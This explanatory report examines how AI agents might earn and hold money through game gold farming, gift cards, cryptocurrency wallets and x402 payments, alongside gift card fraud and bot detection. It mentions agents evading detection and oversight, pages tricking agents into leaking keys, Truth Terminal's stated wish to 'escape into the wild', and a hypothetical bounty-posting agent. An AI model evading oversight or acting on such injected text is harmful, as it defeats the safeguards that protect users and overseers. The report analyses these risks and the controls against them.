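These are good results, but leaving out the characters on which observers disagreed probably made the test easier. Even a program with a high AUC can also lead to many mistaken bans, because most players in a real game are human. Lineage had about 570,000 users in the week studied, so wrongly flagging 1% of the humans could affect more than 5,000 people. To limit such mistakes, NCSoft set a high threshold and checked other evidence, such as whether known bots used the same internet address. It blocked more than 15,000 bot users. People who played by hand for part of the day and ran a bot for the rest could escape detection.

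Bot owners can make their programs less repetitive, but Lee and colleagues found that the more repetitive characters tended to earn more game money. In the formula, a bot with more varied behaviour may have a longer L but a lower v.

Publishers can also trace where the currency goes. Gold farms regularly move their takings to other characters because a ban wipes out whatever the banned character is holding, and these transfers leave a record. Lee and colleagues found that bots owned less than ordinary players did, despite playing for longer.

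In *Crime Scene Reconstruction*, Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues (2017) searched three months of trading records from one Aion server in 2010 for trades in which one character gave another money and got nothing back. These gifts involved 9.7% of the characters in the trading network but accounted for 62% of the money that changed hands. Ordinary players give presents to a few friends, whereas in a gold farm many "farmer" characters send money to a "banker", which sells it to customers. Other characters, called "merchants", sell the items that the farmers collect.

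The researchers wrote strict rules for each role and found 555 suspicious characters in the first month. They then added characters that used the same local networks as the suspects and had traded with them, which brought the total to 2,811. Over three months they identified 49 groups of 6 to 590 members.

Kwon and colleagues describe their strict rules as 100% accurate, but they had adjusted the rules to fit characters they had already inspected by hand. Better evidence is that NCSoft recognised the 555 as malicious and that none of them contested a ban. The researchers accepted missing some gold farmers to avoid accusing innocent players, and they do not estimate how many they missed. Their dollar figures are less convincing than the pattern of trades because they are hard to reconcile. They put even the smallest group's assets at more than $12,000 in a month, yet value all the money that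 changed hands in the network at about $100,000, which is too little for 49 such groups.

Kwon and colleagues recommend banning bankers, because losing one can cost a group the earnings of dozens of farmers, while losing a farmer costs it only the price of an account. Over the 12 weeks they studied, there were 76 bankers and 3,725 farmers. NCSoft had mostly been banning farmers, and the study found that the groups recruited more. Some created the new accounts with other people's identities, so the bans had led to identity theft.

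The same kind of analysis can help when a publisher can see a transfer but not the payment, which is Valve's problem with Counter-Strike skins. In *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!*, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2018) used the network formed by about 6 million trades to infer which were part of a sale for real money.

Evidence of how a seller obtained the currency can also matter in court. In 2007, South Korea made it a crime to sell game goods obtained with bots, punishable by up to five years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $45,000). Selling goods from ordinary play remained legal. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist report that the country's Supreme Court acquitted two dealers in 2009 because nobody had shown that their currency came from anything other than ordinary play.

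### What AI models change

AI models keep getting cheaper, which lowers c, but this alone may not help an agent much. If scripts have pushed hourly sales down to 12.5 cents, an agent that costs 10 cents an hour to run would need its account to survive 600 hours to recover the account's $15 price. A script costing half as much would need only 200 hours. An agent that calls a model every few seconds will almost always cost more to run than a script that doesn't use one.

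Instead of playing the game itself, an agent can write a script to play it and step in when something goes wrong. The running cost is then close to that of the script alone, and the cost of the model becomes a fixed cost shared among all the accounts. If developing a bot costs $1,000 and each account makes $75, as in the table, the owner needs 14 accounts to recover the money. If a model can develop the bot for $100, two accounts are enough.

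AI probably affects repetitive play most by making bots easier to maintain. Regular game updates break bots, so somebody has to keep repairing them. In the Lineage case, this took a team of programmers who received more than half of the proceeds. Models that write good code could let one person do it cheaply. But everyone else could do the same, and the extra bots would push down the price of the currency, so the main result might be more bots rather than higher profits for their owners.

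An agent is more likely to cover its costs by doing work that scripts cannot do. In 2009 this was power-levelling, in which a customer hands over a character for someone else to build up. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimated that customers spent $453 million on it that year. People did all of this work, sometimes with the help of software. Most of the gold-farm workers who told them their pay earned between $0.60 and $1.50 an hour, so these businesses could afford labour that cost about as much as the illustrative AI agent.

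Heeks puts the 2008 price of raising a customer's World of Warcraft character from level 40 to level 60 at about $50. The business doing the playing would receive around 70% of this, or $35, so an agent costing $1 an hour would have to finish in under 35 hours to make a profit. The seller uses the customer's account, so it doesn't have to buy one, and a ban mainly affects the customer.

Agents can also write to customers in their own language at any hour. Chinese gold farms often sold through retailers, who kept about 30% of the price, because the farms lacked the language and marketing skills to sell abroad. Sellers using agents would still have to pay to find customers. An advertisement next to searches for "wow gold" could cost $6–8 per click, and retailers often made a loss on a customer's first order.

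An agent that improvises will be harder to detect by looking for repeated behavior, because it can play differently each session. But it still has to get the currency to a buyer. If 80 agents all send their gold to one character, their trades form the same pattern as those of 80 scripts. Publishers that expect more capable bots should therefore probably put more of their effort into tracking currency transfers.

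### AI agents that play games

AI agents have become much better at playing games without a script. In February 2025, Anthropic showed its model Claude playing Pokémon Red, and by May Google's Gemini had finished Pokémon Blue. Both models had software that helped them read the game and press the buttons. These are offline games for one player, so nobody could buy what the models collected.

Two systems from November 2025 come closer to doing a gold farmer's work. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which uses Gemini, follows instructions in a range of 3D games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. ByteDance's Lumine completed a storyline of about five hours in the online game Genshin Impact, at roughly the speed of a human player. Neither system needed each step programmed, which was the part of making bots that used to require skilled people.

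None of these agents earned money by playing, and their developers had not set them up to do so. Genshin Impact does not let players trade with each other, so an agent that mastered it could sell only the whole account. To profit from a game, an agent would need a skill that other players would pay for and a game that let them pay, and it would have to charge less than both sellers who use scripts and low-paid human players.

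## Gift cards and other prepaid codes

A player who buys a sword from an AI agent could pay with a gift card code, which the agent could receive without a bank account. A gift card is a number, usually with a PIN, that represents money somebody has already paid to a company. In most cases, anyone who knows the number and PIN can spend the balance. An agent could therefore keep the money by storing the code as text, without opening an account or giving a name.

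What a code can buy depends on the type of card. A store card, such as Walmart's, is closed-loop and buys whatever the store sells, which at Walmart used to include other companies' gift cards. A game or app-store card, such as one for Steam or Google Play, adds money to an account. After that, the code is useless and only whoever controls the account can spend the money. A prepaid card on Visa's or Mastercard's network is open-loop, so it comes closest to ordinary money. *A Review on Cryptocurrency Transaction Methods for Money Laundering* (2023) says that banks or credit companies usually issue prepaid cards, that holders can generally reload them, and that EU anti-money-laundering directives try to limit those sold without identification.

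### The life of a code

A physical gift card is worth nothing until it is activated. When a customer pays for it, the till sends the company that keeps the balances a request to activate the code. The shop, the company whose brand is on the card and the company that keeps the balances may be separate businesses, so each may see only part of what happens.

| Stage | What the companies can see | What they can stop |
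|---|---|---|
| Issue | Which codes exist and which shops have them | Theft of codes, through better packaging |
| Sale and activation | The shop, the time, the amount and the number of cards | A suspicious purchase |
| Balance check | Which code someone is asking about, and how often | Unusual patterns of checks |
| Redemption | Where someone spends the code, or which account receives the money | The purchase, or later use of the account |
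| Resale | Usually nothing | Usually nothing until someone tries to redeem the code |

There may be very little time to stop fraudsters from spending gift card codes. ProPublica, a US investigative news organisation, described how a man posing as an FBI agent persuaded a retired teacher in New York State to buy four $500 Walmart cards in February 2020 and text him the codes. She bought them at 3:15 pm. By 5:47 pm, Qinbin Chen, a dealer in Virginia, had bought the codes and passed them to an accomplice near a Walmart there. Eight minutes later the accomplice used them to buy other companies' gift cards, which Chen sold to a buyer in China. Walmart could not trace the money further, and the teacher never recovered it. A jury later convicted Chen, who according to the Department of Justice oversaw the laundering of about $7 million in gift cards.

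### Why codes sell at a discount

A $100 store code is usually worth less than $100 in cash, because cash can buy the same things and many others. The buyer also takes a risk, since the seller can keep a copy of the code and spend it first. Suppose a buyer values each dollar of store credit at u dollars in cash and thinks there is a probability q that the code will turn out to be empty or frozen. The most that buyer should pay for a code with face value F is

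price = (1 − q) × u × F

With invented values of 0.90 for u and 5% for q, a $100 code is worth at most $85.50. A code that is probably stolen has a higher q and sells for less. Chen might pay $70 for a stolen $100 Walmart code, though this was one launderer's price, not a general market rate. He could then sell a $100 Apple card for close to its face value, because Chinese players wanted American game credit but had no US credit cards to buy it with.

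Chen offered one of his helpers 3% of the value of the cards the helper converted, or $300 on a day when he converted $10,000. The $30 difference attracted competitors, and by 2021 Chen was complaining that his profits were shrinking because so many people were reselling cards in China. Extra bots push down the price of game gold in much the same way.

The discount is effectively a fee for turning codes into cash. An agent that could sell codes for only 70% of their face value would need to ask for a $143 code to get $100. It could avoid the loss by spending the code with the issuer, but only if the issuer sold something the agent needed.

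### Fraud and organised theft

Gift card fraud losses that consumers reported to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) nearly doubled from 2020 to 2021 and have changed little since. They were about $125 million in 2020, according to *New Maryland Gift Card Law Tackles Fraud* by AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. They rose to $233 million in 2021, according to FTC figures also published by AARP, then fell slightly to nearly $217 million in 2023 and $212 million in 2024. The 2024 figure is from the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network Data Book 2024* (2025). AARP's *Read This Before Buying Another Gift Card* reports losses of at least $233 million for 2025, the latest full year.

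Gift cards have become less prominent among the ways fraudsters take money. In 2021, the FTC's *Scammers prefer gift cards, but not just any card will do* found that fraud victims mentioned gift cards far more often than any other payment method. By 2024, gift cards had fallen to sixth, behind credit cards, payment apps, debit cards, bank transfers and cryptocurrency. Victims reported losing $1.42 billion in cryptocurrency that year, nearly seven times as much as through gift cards.

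The FTC does not verify these reports, and most victims never file one. Only 18% of the fraud reports in 2024 named a payment method. People aged 60 and over reported losing $118 million through gift cards in 2023, more than half of the total reported gift card losses that year, according to the FTC's *Open Letter On Gift Card Scams Against Older Adults*.

Gangs also steal from gift cards without contacting a victim. In "card draining", thieves take cards from a rack, copy the codes, repair the packaging and put the cards back. When a customer later loads money onto one, the thieves spend it. The US Department of Homeland Security set up a task force called Project Red Hook to investigate Chinese organised crime groups that do this. In April 2024, ProPublica reported that police had arrested about 100 people for card draining in 18 months. The head of the task force estimated that another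 1,000 might be involved, mostly as low-paid "runners".

One man arrested in Florida told police that his employer paid him 30 cents for each card he returned to a rack. ICE, the US immigration and customs enforcement agency, described a car containing 6,032 stolen cards, which would have held $1.886 million if customers had bought and activated them all. The gangs often spend the balances on iPhones and other electronics, which they resell in China. PYMNTS's *Gift Cards Provide 'Perfect Exit' for Criminal Syndicates*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, adds that they then convert the proceeds to digital currency.

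Consumers' reports probably miss much of this theft. A Target loss prevention officer said in 2023 that card draining had cost the company's customers $300 million, while the FTC's total for all gift card scams at all retailers from 2019 to 2023 was close to $1 billion. The arrests have not ended it either. In December 2025, Texas investigators announced the arrest of three men accused of stealing an estimated $14 million in a scheme that apparently began that May, according to Money Talks News' *Gift Card Scheme Took an Estimated $14 Million From Shoppers in Texas* (2026).

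### How AI agents might use gift cards

An agent might buy a card for its principal, accept codes as payment, or handle codes that someone obtained by fraud. Bitrefill, which sells gift cards for cryptocurrency, already lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude search for cards and buy them through MCP, a protocol that connects AI models to outside tools, according to its *eCommerce MCP Server*. *Bitrefill Plugin*, from Base, a blockchain network developed by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, describes a version in which the agent pays with a stablecoin and receives the code in the chat, and the user does not need a Bitrefill account. These are sellers' instructions, so they show that agents can buy cards this way but not how many do.

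With such a service, an agent can use a stablecoin to buy from Amazon or Uber without first exchanging it for dollars. *A Review on Cryptocurrency Transaction Methods for Money Laundering* had already warned that people in some countries could live anonymously on cryptocurrency by buying gift cards from sites that ask for little information. An agent that controlled its own wallet could in principle use the same method to buy anything sold by shops that accept the cards.

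Base advises users not to let the agent buy gift cards through Bitrefill's MCP connection without approval. This is sensible because once a card's code appears in a chat, anyone who reads the chat can spend it. A fraudulent web page might also trick the agent into revealing the code. ChatGPT Wallet is safer in this respect because the agent never sees the card number.

ProPublica's investigations and the FTC's figures do not document any AI agent accepting codes as payment or handling stolen ones. But ProPublica and the FTC were not looking for agents, and a shop may not be able to tell whether a person or a program redeemed a code. Any account of what agents might do with such codes therefore relies mostly on inference.

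Payment in codes would suit an agent with no bank account and a customer who didn't want to know whom they were paying. But the agent would struggle to tell whether a code was stolen or whether the customer had kept a copy. It could protect itself by redeeming the code immediately, but if the code was for Steam or Apple, the money would then sit in an account that the company could close.

Thieves already use ordinary software to learn when a customer has loaded a gift card. Police in New Hampshire found a program that appeared to be checking gift card numbers in real time. An AI model would add little to that, but it could be more useful to fraudsters in the long conversations that persuade victims to buy cards. An agent could also handle a stolen code by accident if someone asked it to buy the cheapest Apple card and the cheapest seller was selling stolen codes.

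### Which controls work

Purchase limits work only if stores enforce them. In 2018, Walmart, Target and Best Buy agreed with the attorneys general of New York and Pennsylvania to cap each card at $500 and limit how many a customer could buy at once. Walmart's limit is four cards, the number the retired teacher bought, so it capped her loss at $2,000 but did not prevent it. ProPublica reported, citing police reports and a Walmart employee, that staff often ignored the limit. One 82-year-old woman bought $14,000 worth of cards at two Walmart stores. Tills that automatically blocked a fifth card would enforce the limit more reliably than busy cashiers.

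The three retailers also agreed to restrict or end the purchase of gift cards with other gift cards. Target had already done so that summer, and a customer told The Intercept (2018) that the policy "changed overnight". Walmart allowed these purchases until 2022, which let Chen expand his business. The bans closed off one way of moving stolen money, but they did not stop fraudsters from asking for Target cards. The FTC found that in the first nine months of 2021, victims who paid with Target cards reported a median loss of $2,500, far more than victims who paid with other commonly reported brands.

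A seller can also delay activation, so that a code starts working only some time after the sale. A one-day delay would have given the teacher until the next afternoon to realise what had happened and report the codes, but it would also inconvenience people buying last-minute presents. The FTC's open letter, written by an advisory committee, recommends more "friction" to slow fraudsters down but gives no figures on how well it works. If a card needs a PIN, supplying it at checkout instead of printing it on the card might be a neater way to prevent card draining, because a thief could not copy the PIN from the rack.

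Walmart's Redemption system checks how soon a gift card is used after it is loaded. It can freeze the balance if, for example, someone buys cards in Pennsylvania and someone else spends them in Texas soon afterwards. *How Walmart is fighting back against gift card scams* (Fox Business) reports Walmart's statements that the government had returned $4 million to thousands of customers and that calls to its law enforcement response team had fallen by more than half. But ProPublica found that the system caught only a small fraction of the fraud, and $4 million is less than Chen's group laundered. Freezing can also depend on victims' reports. The FTC's *Avoiding and Reporting Gift Card Scams* (2023) tells victims to report the card to its issuer and ask for their money back, but the balance may be gone by then.

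National figures are consistent with these controls having some effect. Between 2024 and 2025, reported gift card losses rose by about 10%, while all reported fraud losses rose by $3.4 billion, or 27%, according to AARP. But fraudsters may have moved to other payment methods. When the money transfer company MoneyGram suspended its service at some Walmarts in 2017, fraudsters began asking victims for gift cards instead.

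Nawrocki (2026) reports that six states have imposed duties on shops in the past five years, mostly by requiring warning signs, and that Maryland and New Jersey have also set rules on packaging, record-keeping and staff training. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025) notes that New Jersey's law covers only physical cards. It would therefore not apply to a code that an agent buys online and receives in a chat.

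### People without bank accounts

Tighter rules could harm people who have no bank account and use prepaid cards to shop online or avoid carrying cash. Walmart told ProPublica that its financial services had saved such customers $6 billion in fees. This is weak evidence about gift cards, because it is the company's own figure and also covers services such as cashing cheques, but the concern is still reasonable. Some people also choose to avoid other ways of paying. The teacher, for example, had stayed away from credit cards and digital payments because she worried about security and privacy.

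Secure packaging, a PIN issued at checkout and a ban on buying gift cards with gift cards place almost no burden on honest customers. Identity checks are harder on people without documents, especially those who use a reloadable open-loop card in place of a bank account. A mistaken freeze could leave them unable to buy food, so a company that freezes balances needs a quick way to release them. When ProPublica investigated Walmart, the company had not returned any of the money it had frozen since 2017.

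Legislators can exempt cards of little use as money. Alston & Bird (2025), another law firm, describes a Pennsylvania bill that would exempt restaurants and entertainment businesses whose cards work only with affiliated merchants. Weak protection also hurts people without bank accounts, since a thief who empties a prepaid card may take most of what they have. The strongest case is for controls that protect the code itself, with identity checks reserved for open-loop cards that can hold large sums.

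## Cryptocurrency held by software

Much of the worry about agents with their own money is about cryptocurrency because Bitcoin, unlike gift cards and game gold, does not depend on a company that can cancel it.

### Why a key is enough

A cryptocurrency wallet begins with a private key, which is a very large random number. Software uses it to calculate a public key and then an address, which works like an account number. The calculation is practically impossible to reverse, so an owner can publish the address without revealing the key. To spend money, the owner's software writes a transaction and signs it with the private key. The computers that run the network check that the signature fits the address and that the address holds enough money. They do not check who signed, and the transaction does not have to include a name.

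A program can operate a cryptocurrency wallet. Marino and Juels expect developers to give some agents a wallet, but they also think an agent could work out how to use one by itself with public software libraries. They do not report a case of this.

Banks are much harder for software to use than blockchains. Gong (2026) explains in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software cannot simply become a counterparty in traditional finance, because somebody has to open an account, pass identity and anti-money-laundering checks, and agree on who is liable if something goes wrong. The account therefore belongs to a person or company, even if the agent makes every payment. Blockchains already support addresses that software controls. Gong thinks this lets people experiment with agents there sooner, but not that it makes blockchains safer.

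A key is a number, so people can copy it. If an agent's creator keeps a copy, either can spend the money, and the ledger will not show which one did. A payment from the agent's wallet is therefore weak evidence that the agent decided to make it.

### Wallets with spending rules

The simplest arrangement is a self-custodied wallet whose key the agent can read. The agent can then pay anyone at any time, up to the whole balance. Anyone who tricks the agent into revealing the key can do the same, which is a danger for a program that reads web pages and messages from strangers.

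On 11 February 2026 the US cryptocurrency company Coinbase launched a wallet for agents that keeps the key away from them. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes limits on how much an agent can spend per session and per transaction. Coinbase's systems sign the payments an agent requests, and the key stays in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that even the machine's administrators cannot look into. According to Coinbase's *Security*, neither Coinbase nor Amazon, whose servers it uses, has access to the key. Coinbase also screens every transfer against the US sanctions list and blocks payments to listed addresses before they reach the blockchain. The cryptocurrency wallet maker MetaMask offers agents a wallet that protects keys in a similar way.

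Coinbase calls its agent wallets "non-custodial", meaning that the user, not the company, controls the money. But Coinbase runs the signing service, so it can refuse a payment, which matters more for safety than the label. Coinbase may know very little about the user. Base's *CDP Agentic Wallet* explains that users sign in with an emailed one-time code, which shows only that somebody controls an inbox. The wallet is better at limiting what an agent spends than at establishing who is behind it, and the limits work only if a person sets them and the agent cannot raise them.

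In June 2026 Coinbase added accounts for AI agents in which the company holds the money. The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots* (2026) describes sub-accounts that separate an agent's funds from the rest of its user's balance, with limits on transactions and withdrawals. Lincoln Murr, who runs Coinbase's AI products, said the fear of an AI going "rogue" was part of the reason for the safety features. He also said he lets an agent rebalance his holdings every week and gives it a little extra, such as $10, to experiment with.

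| Type of wallet | Who can use the key | What the company knows about the user | What can stop a payment in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-custodied | Anyone with a copy, including the agent | There is no company | Nothing |
| Agent wallet with spending rules | Sealed hardware, at the agent's request | At least an email address | Spending limits and sanctions screening |
| Company-held account | The company | Who the account holder is | Spending limits, screening or closure of the account |

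### How an x402 payment works

Suppose an agent wants a page of market data that costs one cent. A card payment would make no sense, because the fee would be larger than the price. With x402, the standard for charging agents per request, the purchase goes as follows, according to Coinbase's *How x402 Works*:

1. The agent asks the seller's server for the page, as a browser would.
2. The server answers with the web's code 402, "Payment Required". It adds the price, the address to pay and the payment options it accepts.
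3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to move one cent to that address, usually in the stablecoin USDC. No money has moved yet.
4. The agent repeats its request with the signed authorisation attached.
5. The server usually passes the authorisation to a facilitator, a company that handles payments for sellers. The facilitator checks that it is valid.
6. The server prepares the page and asks the facilitator to settle the payment.
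7. The facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain and waits for the network to confirm it.
8. The server sends the agent the page and a receipt.

The facilitator covers the network's transaction fee, so the agent needs only USDC. Cloudflare's *x402* says buyers pay "without accounts, sessions, or API keys". None of these eight steps requires anyone to ask who the agent is or whom it works for, although a seller or facilitator could refuse payments from particular addresses.

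The number of payments overstates how much agents buy this way. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined x402 payments on the Base network from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 and found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each. In 21% of them, a wallet paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64% were between wallets in the same linked group. The remaining 15% went to somebody outside any group the researchers could identify.

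Some payments within a group may reflect real customers, for example if one company runs wallets for many users. But faking activity is cheap, because facilitators pay the fees. Ling and colleagues calculate that all 136.7 million payments cost only about $356,000 in fees. When Coinbase launched its agent wallet, it described x402 as "battle-tested" with over 50 million transactions. By then, three wallets had made 27 million payments on Base almost entirely to themselves.

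### Marino and Juels's argument

Marino and Juels argue that an agent with cryptocurrency is more dangerous than the same agent with money in a bank. Their argument has five premises:

1. Blockchain payments are hard to block. A bank can refuse a payment or freeze an account, and governments rely on banks to do so. A self-custodied wallet has no bank.
2. The payments are hard to reverse. Once the network has accepted a transaction, ordinarily nobody can undo it.
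3. The payments are pseudonymous. The ledger shows addresses, so investigators may not know who paid, or whether the payer was a person or an agent.
4. Agreements can enforce themselves. A smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain, can hold money and release it automatically when somebody meets its conditions.
5. Bank money does not have these properties.

They conclude that access to cryptocurrency creates new kinds of risk. A harmful agent could keep spending because nobody could stop it, and it could hide among human users. It could also recruit suppliers who would not otherwise trust it to pay, because the contract guarantees payment. Their most extreme example is an agent that bets on the deaths of politicians and then posts a bounty for killing them.

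#### Can anyone block the payments?

Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, and do so on a large scale. According to the law firm EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, froze more than $2.24 billion at 4,858 addresses in 12 months. Only 3.6% of the addresses it has blacklisted have come off the list. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the two issuers froze about $2.4 billion within hours of the October 2026 attack on the Binance exchange, and that some of the wallets did not belong to the hackers.

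Marino and Juels acknowledge that issuers can freeze stablecoins, but say that criminals launder money with them anyway. The figures support this. In *Tether freeze unit T3 FCU passes $450M mark*, Batycka cites an estimate of $158 billion in illicit cryptocurrency flows in 2025. Tether has frozen just over $7 billion across all years, about a twentieth of that amount, according to 채 (2026) in *테더·트론·체이널리시스, 신고 기다리지 않고 트론 USDT 범죄자금 선제 동결한다*. The comparison is rough, because the same money can be counted several times as it moves and much of it is not in USDT, Tether's stablecoin. On 12 November 2026, Tether and two partners announced a task force to freeze criminal funds on the Tron network before anyone reports them, but it has no verified results yet.

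The larger difficulty is that an issuer needs a reason to freeze an address, and an agent that quietly traded and rented servers would not give it one. An agent could also hold Bitcoin, which has no issuer, if it could tolerate the changing price. Still, the premise is weakest for the payments agents are most likely to make, because x402 buyers mostly pay in USDC, which its issuer, Circle, can freeze. A bank can stop an unidentified customer before the first payment, whereas Circle can act only after somebody has noticed a problem.

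#### Can anyone reverse them?

Marino and Juels concede that the Ethereum network has rolled back transactions at least once and that some smart contracts have "escape hatches". A rollback requires the network's operators to agree, so it doesn't help someone whose agent mistyped an amount. Tether can destroy frozen tokens, and in 2025 it destroyed more than half of those it froze. Destroying them takes the money from a thief but does not in itself return it to the victim.

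Cryptocurrency payments are much harder to recover than card payments, which the card company can refund, but only slightly harder to recover than money spent on gift cards. The retired teacher who bought Walmart cards for a fraudster never got her money back either. Marino and Juels's argument is stronger for harmful smart contracts. If an agent published a pyramid scheme as a contract that nobody could delete, the scheme could keep attracting victims after the agent was shut down, whereas a bank could close an account used for the same fraud.

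#### How much does the ledger hide?

A public ledger shows every payment, which makes some activity easier to trace than it would be at a bank. Without a warrant or a company's cooperation, Ling and colleagues traced one operation, lnpay, in which a single funder sent 337 wallets identical sums of $40 or $50. These wallets made 31.6 million payments to one central address, which sent 98% of the money back to the funder.

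They got the name "lnpay" from a public catalogue where the operation advertised itself. Without that listing, they could have traced the money in detail without knowing whose it was. They also could not link about 457,000 payers to any group. The ledger does not record whether an AI agent, an ordinary script or a person made a payment. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks the same on a blockchain as any other authorised USDC transfer of its type. Marino and Juels are therefore right that the harm agents do with cryptocurrency would be hard to measure. But once investigators have tied one address to an agent, they may be able to follow its money more easily than they could through several banks.

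#### Do the payments remove the need for trust?

Smart contracts only partly remove the need for trust. A smart contract can confirm by itself that a token has moved on the same blockchain, but it needs an outside report to confirm that a server ran or a person did a job, and both sides have to trust whoever supplies that report. This limit applies to an assassination bounty and also to an honest agent that wants to hire a translator.

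x402 protects sellers much better than buyers. The seller has a valid signed payment before it does any work. The agent receives the page only after the money has moved, and if the page is blank it cannot ask a card company for a refund. An agent that buys from strangers still has to trust them.

### Buying computing power without an exchange

Most goods are priced in ordinary money, and most cryptocurrency exchanges have to identify their customers, so an agent that wants dollars will usually need a person with identity documents. Marino and Juels answer that some exchanges enforce these checks poorly and that people increasingly use stablecoins directly as money.

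An agent that wants a server can avoid the exchange's checks by paying a hosting company that accepts USDC, because it then doesn't need dollars. The seller might be honest and not know that its customer is a program. For other goods, the agent could use a stablecoin to buy a gift card through a service such as Bitrefill. How much the exchange's checks limit agents therefore depends on how many companies accept cryptocurrency for what agents want. Computing power matters most because an agent cannot run without it.

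Coinbase wants such a market. Reppel and Nickerson write that agents will "pay for their own compute" and create "truly self-sustaining machine economies". The Block reported in June 2026 that more than 10,000 online merchants had integrated x402, but far fewer take in much money. In the same month, Coinbase's catalogue for x402 sellers listed 25,163 products or services payable on Base. Ling and colleagues found that these listings directed payments to only 811 addresses. Of those, 624 had ever received a payment and 97 had earned at least $100. Half of the 624 had earned less than $4. The researchers also contacted the 910 websites behind the listings, and only 474 responded with a working request for payment.

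These figures cover sellers of every kind, so fewer must be selling computing power through the catalogue. The way sellers charge also hints that such sales are small. The cost of running a model is often unknown until the job is done, so a seller might want the buyer to authorise a maximum and then charge for actual use. x402 allows this, but the 11 addresses that offered it had earned at most $1,041 between them. However, a seller could instead charge a fixed price for an hour on a server.

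Sellers in the catalogue received only about $188,000 that can be shown to have come from buyers with no visible link to them. That is about $670 a day, which would be a small market for computing power. The true figure could be much higher, because another $12.6 million went to addresses outside the catalogue, and some of these may belong to private services. The count also excludes hosting companies that accept Bitcoin or stablecoins without using x402.

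x402 allows sellers to check customers' identities but does not require it. A company that rents out expensive machines has its own reasons to know its customers, since it gets the complaints if they send spam or attack other computers. An agent with USDC can probably rent a small server or pay for some model use without giving a name, but there is much less reason to think it could rent a large cluster that way. The objection about exchanges therefore fails in principle, though in practice an agent with only cryptocurrency still has a narrow choice of things to buy.

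### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, which Marino and Juels call Terminal of Truths, is often described as the first AI millionaire. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, controls the money. IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal* quotes him as saying that he manages the wallet and will transfer it to a trust or similar legal entity. The article adds that the agent can only produce text and memes and cannot trade.

In July 2024 the agent asked the investor Marc Andreessen on X for money to cover hardware, technical support and a "stipend" for Ayrey. It also wrote that it wanted "a chance to escape into the wild". Ayrey told the BBC that Andreessen checked privately whether the agent was really autonomous and then sent $50,000 in Bitcoin. *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (BBC, 2025) reports that Andreessen did not respond to a request for comment.

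Other people created GOAT, the token the agent later promoted. According to IQ.wiki, the agent's holdings, including 1.93 million GOAT, once had a value of more than $832,000, while Marino and Juels give a figure of over $1 million. Both are paper values based on the latest price, like the totals for the Counter-Strike market.

Admirers also donated a large amount of another joke token, Fartcoin. Vasileva, in *Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal*, reports that Ayrey later sold most of it privately to avoid crashing the market and kept more than $7.4 million worth. The agent attracted the gifts with its posts, but Ayrey always controlled the money and decided what to sell, when and to whom.

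### Lobstar Wilde

Lobstar Wilde had much more freedom. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, announced on 20 February 2026 that he had given the agent a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, the Solana network's currency. Its job was to become a millionaire and make no mistakes. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that Pash also gave it an X account and access to trading services, and that he cared less about guardrails than about giving it desires and autonomy.

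Strangers soon created a token called LOBSTAR and put 5% of the supply in the agent's wallet. The agent began regularly sending small amounts to people who asked for help, often adding an insult. When a user asked for 4 SOL to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster, the agent tried to send about $300 worth of LOBSTAR but instead sent its entire holding of about 53 million tokens, worth $441,000 on paper.

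According to Pash, the agent had forgotten what it owned because an earlier session crashed before saving its memory. The new session had the agent's notes and personality, but no record that the wallet already held a fortune in LOBSTAR. The agent bought a few tokens for the tip, checked the balance, assumed it was all from the new purchase and sent everything. ForkLog reports another theory, from an X user who thought the agent had meant to send 52,439 tokens and got the number wrong by a factor of a thousand. Pash's account is more credible because he had access to the agent's files. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to the agent misunderstanding the request, whereas in Pash's account it understood the request but misread its balance.

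The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000, or 9% of their paper value. Small tokens often trade against an automated pool, which holds a stock of the token and a stock of some other currency and sets the price by the ratio between them. In the standard design, ignoring fees, a seller receives this share of the paper value:

share received = N ÷ (N + n)

Here n is the number of tokens sold and N is the number already in the pool. A seller gets 9% if the pool holds about a tenth as many tokens as they are selling. If LOBSTAR had traded in one such pool, the other side of the pool would have held about $44,000. Nobody could have taken out $441,000, even by selling slowly, unless new buyers put more money in.

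Publicity about the mistake pushed up the price until the same tokens had a paper value of almost $550,000. The agent's wallet reportedly passed $300,000 by the end of that weekend because of renewed interest and the fees it received when other people traded LOBSTAR.

The agent decided to give the tip and sent it, but Pash had allowed it to send everything it had in one transaction. Blockchain transactions are final, as Marino and Juels warn, so the mistake could not be undone. A cap of $1,000 per transfer, like those Coinbase had announced nine days before Pash launched the agent, would have stopped the payment without blocking the agent's usual tips.

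Both agents got rich because people gave them tokens for being famous and other people speculated on those tokens, not because the agents traded well or sold anything useful. An unknown agent would have to find paying work.

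## Gig platforms and whether an agent can earn more than it costs

An AI agent that receives no gifts has to sell something, and digital work is the obvious choice. On freelance platforms such as Upwork, clients post jobs that need only a computer, such as designing a menu, cleaning up a spreadsheet or editing a video, so an agent could in principle do them from start to finish. Its profit would depend on how often clients accepted its work and how much each attempt cost, and its ability to collect the money would depend on the platform.

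### How a job becomes a payout

Suppose a café owner offers $200 for a new menu design. A freelancer with an account on the platform sends him a proposal with her price. If he picks her, they agree on a contract, and for a fixed-price job he normally deposits the money with the platform before she starts. She delivers the files, and he accepts them, asks for changes or opens a dispute. Once he accepts, the platform deducts its fee and adds the rest to her balance, which she can withdraw to a bank account or payment service.

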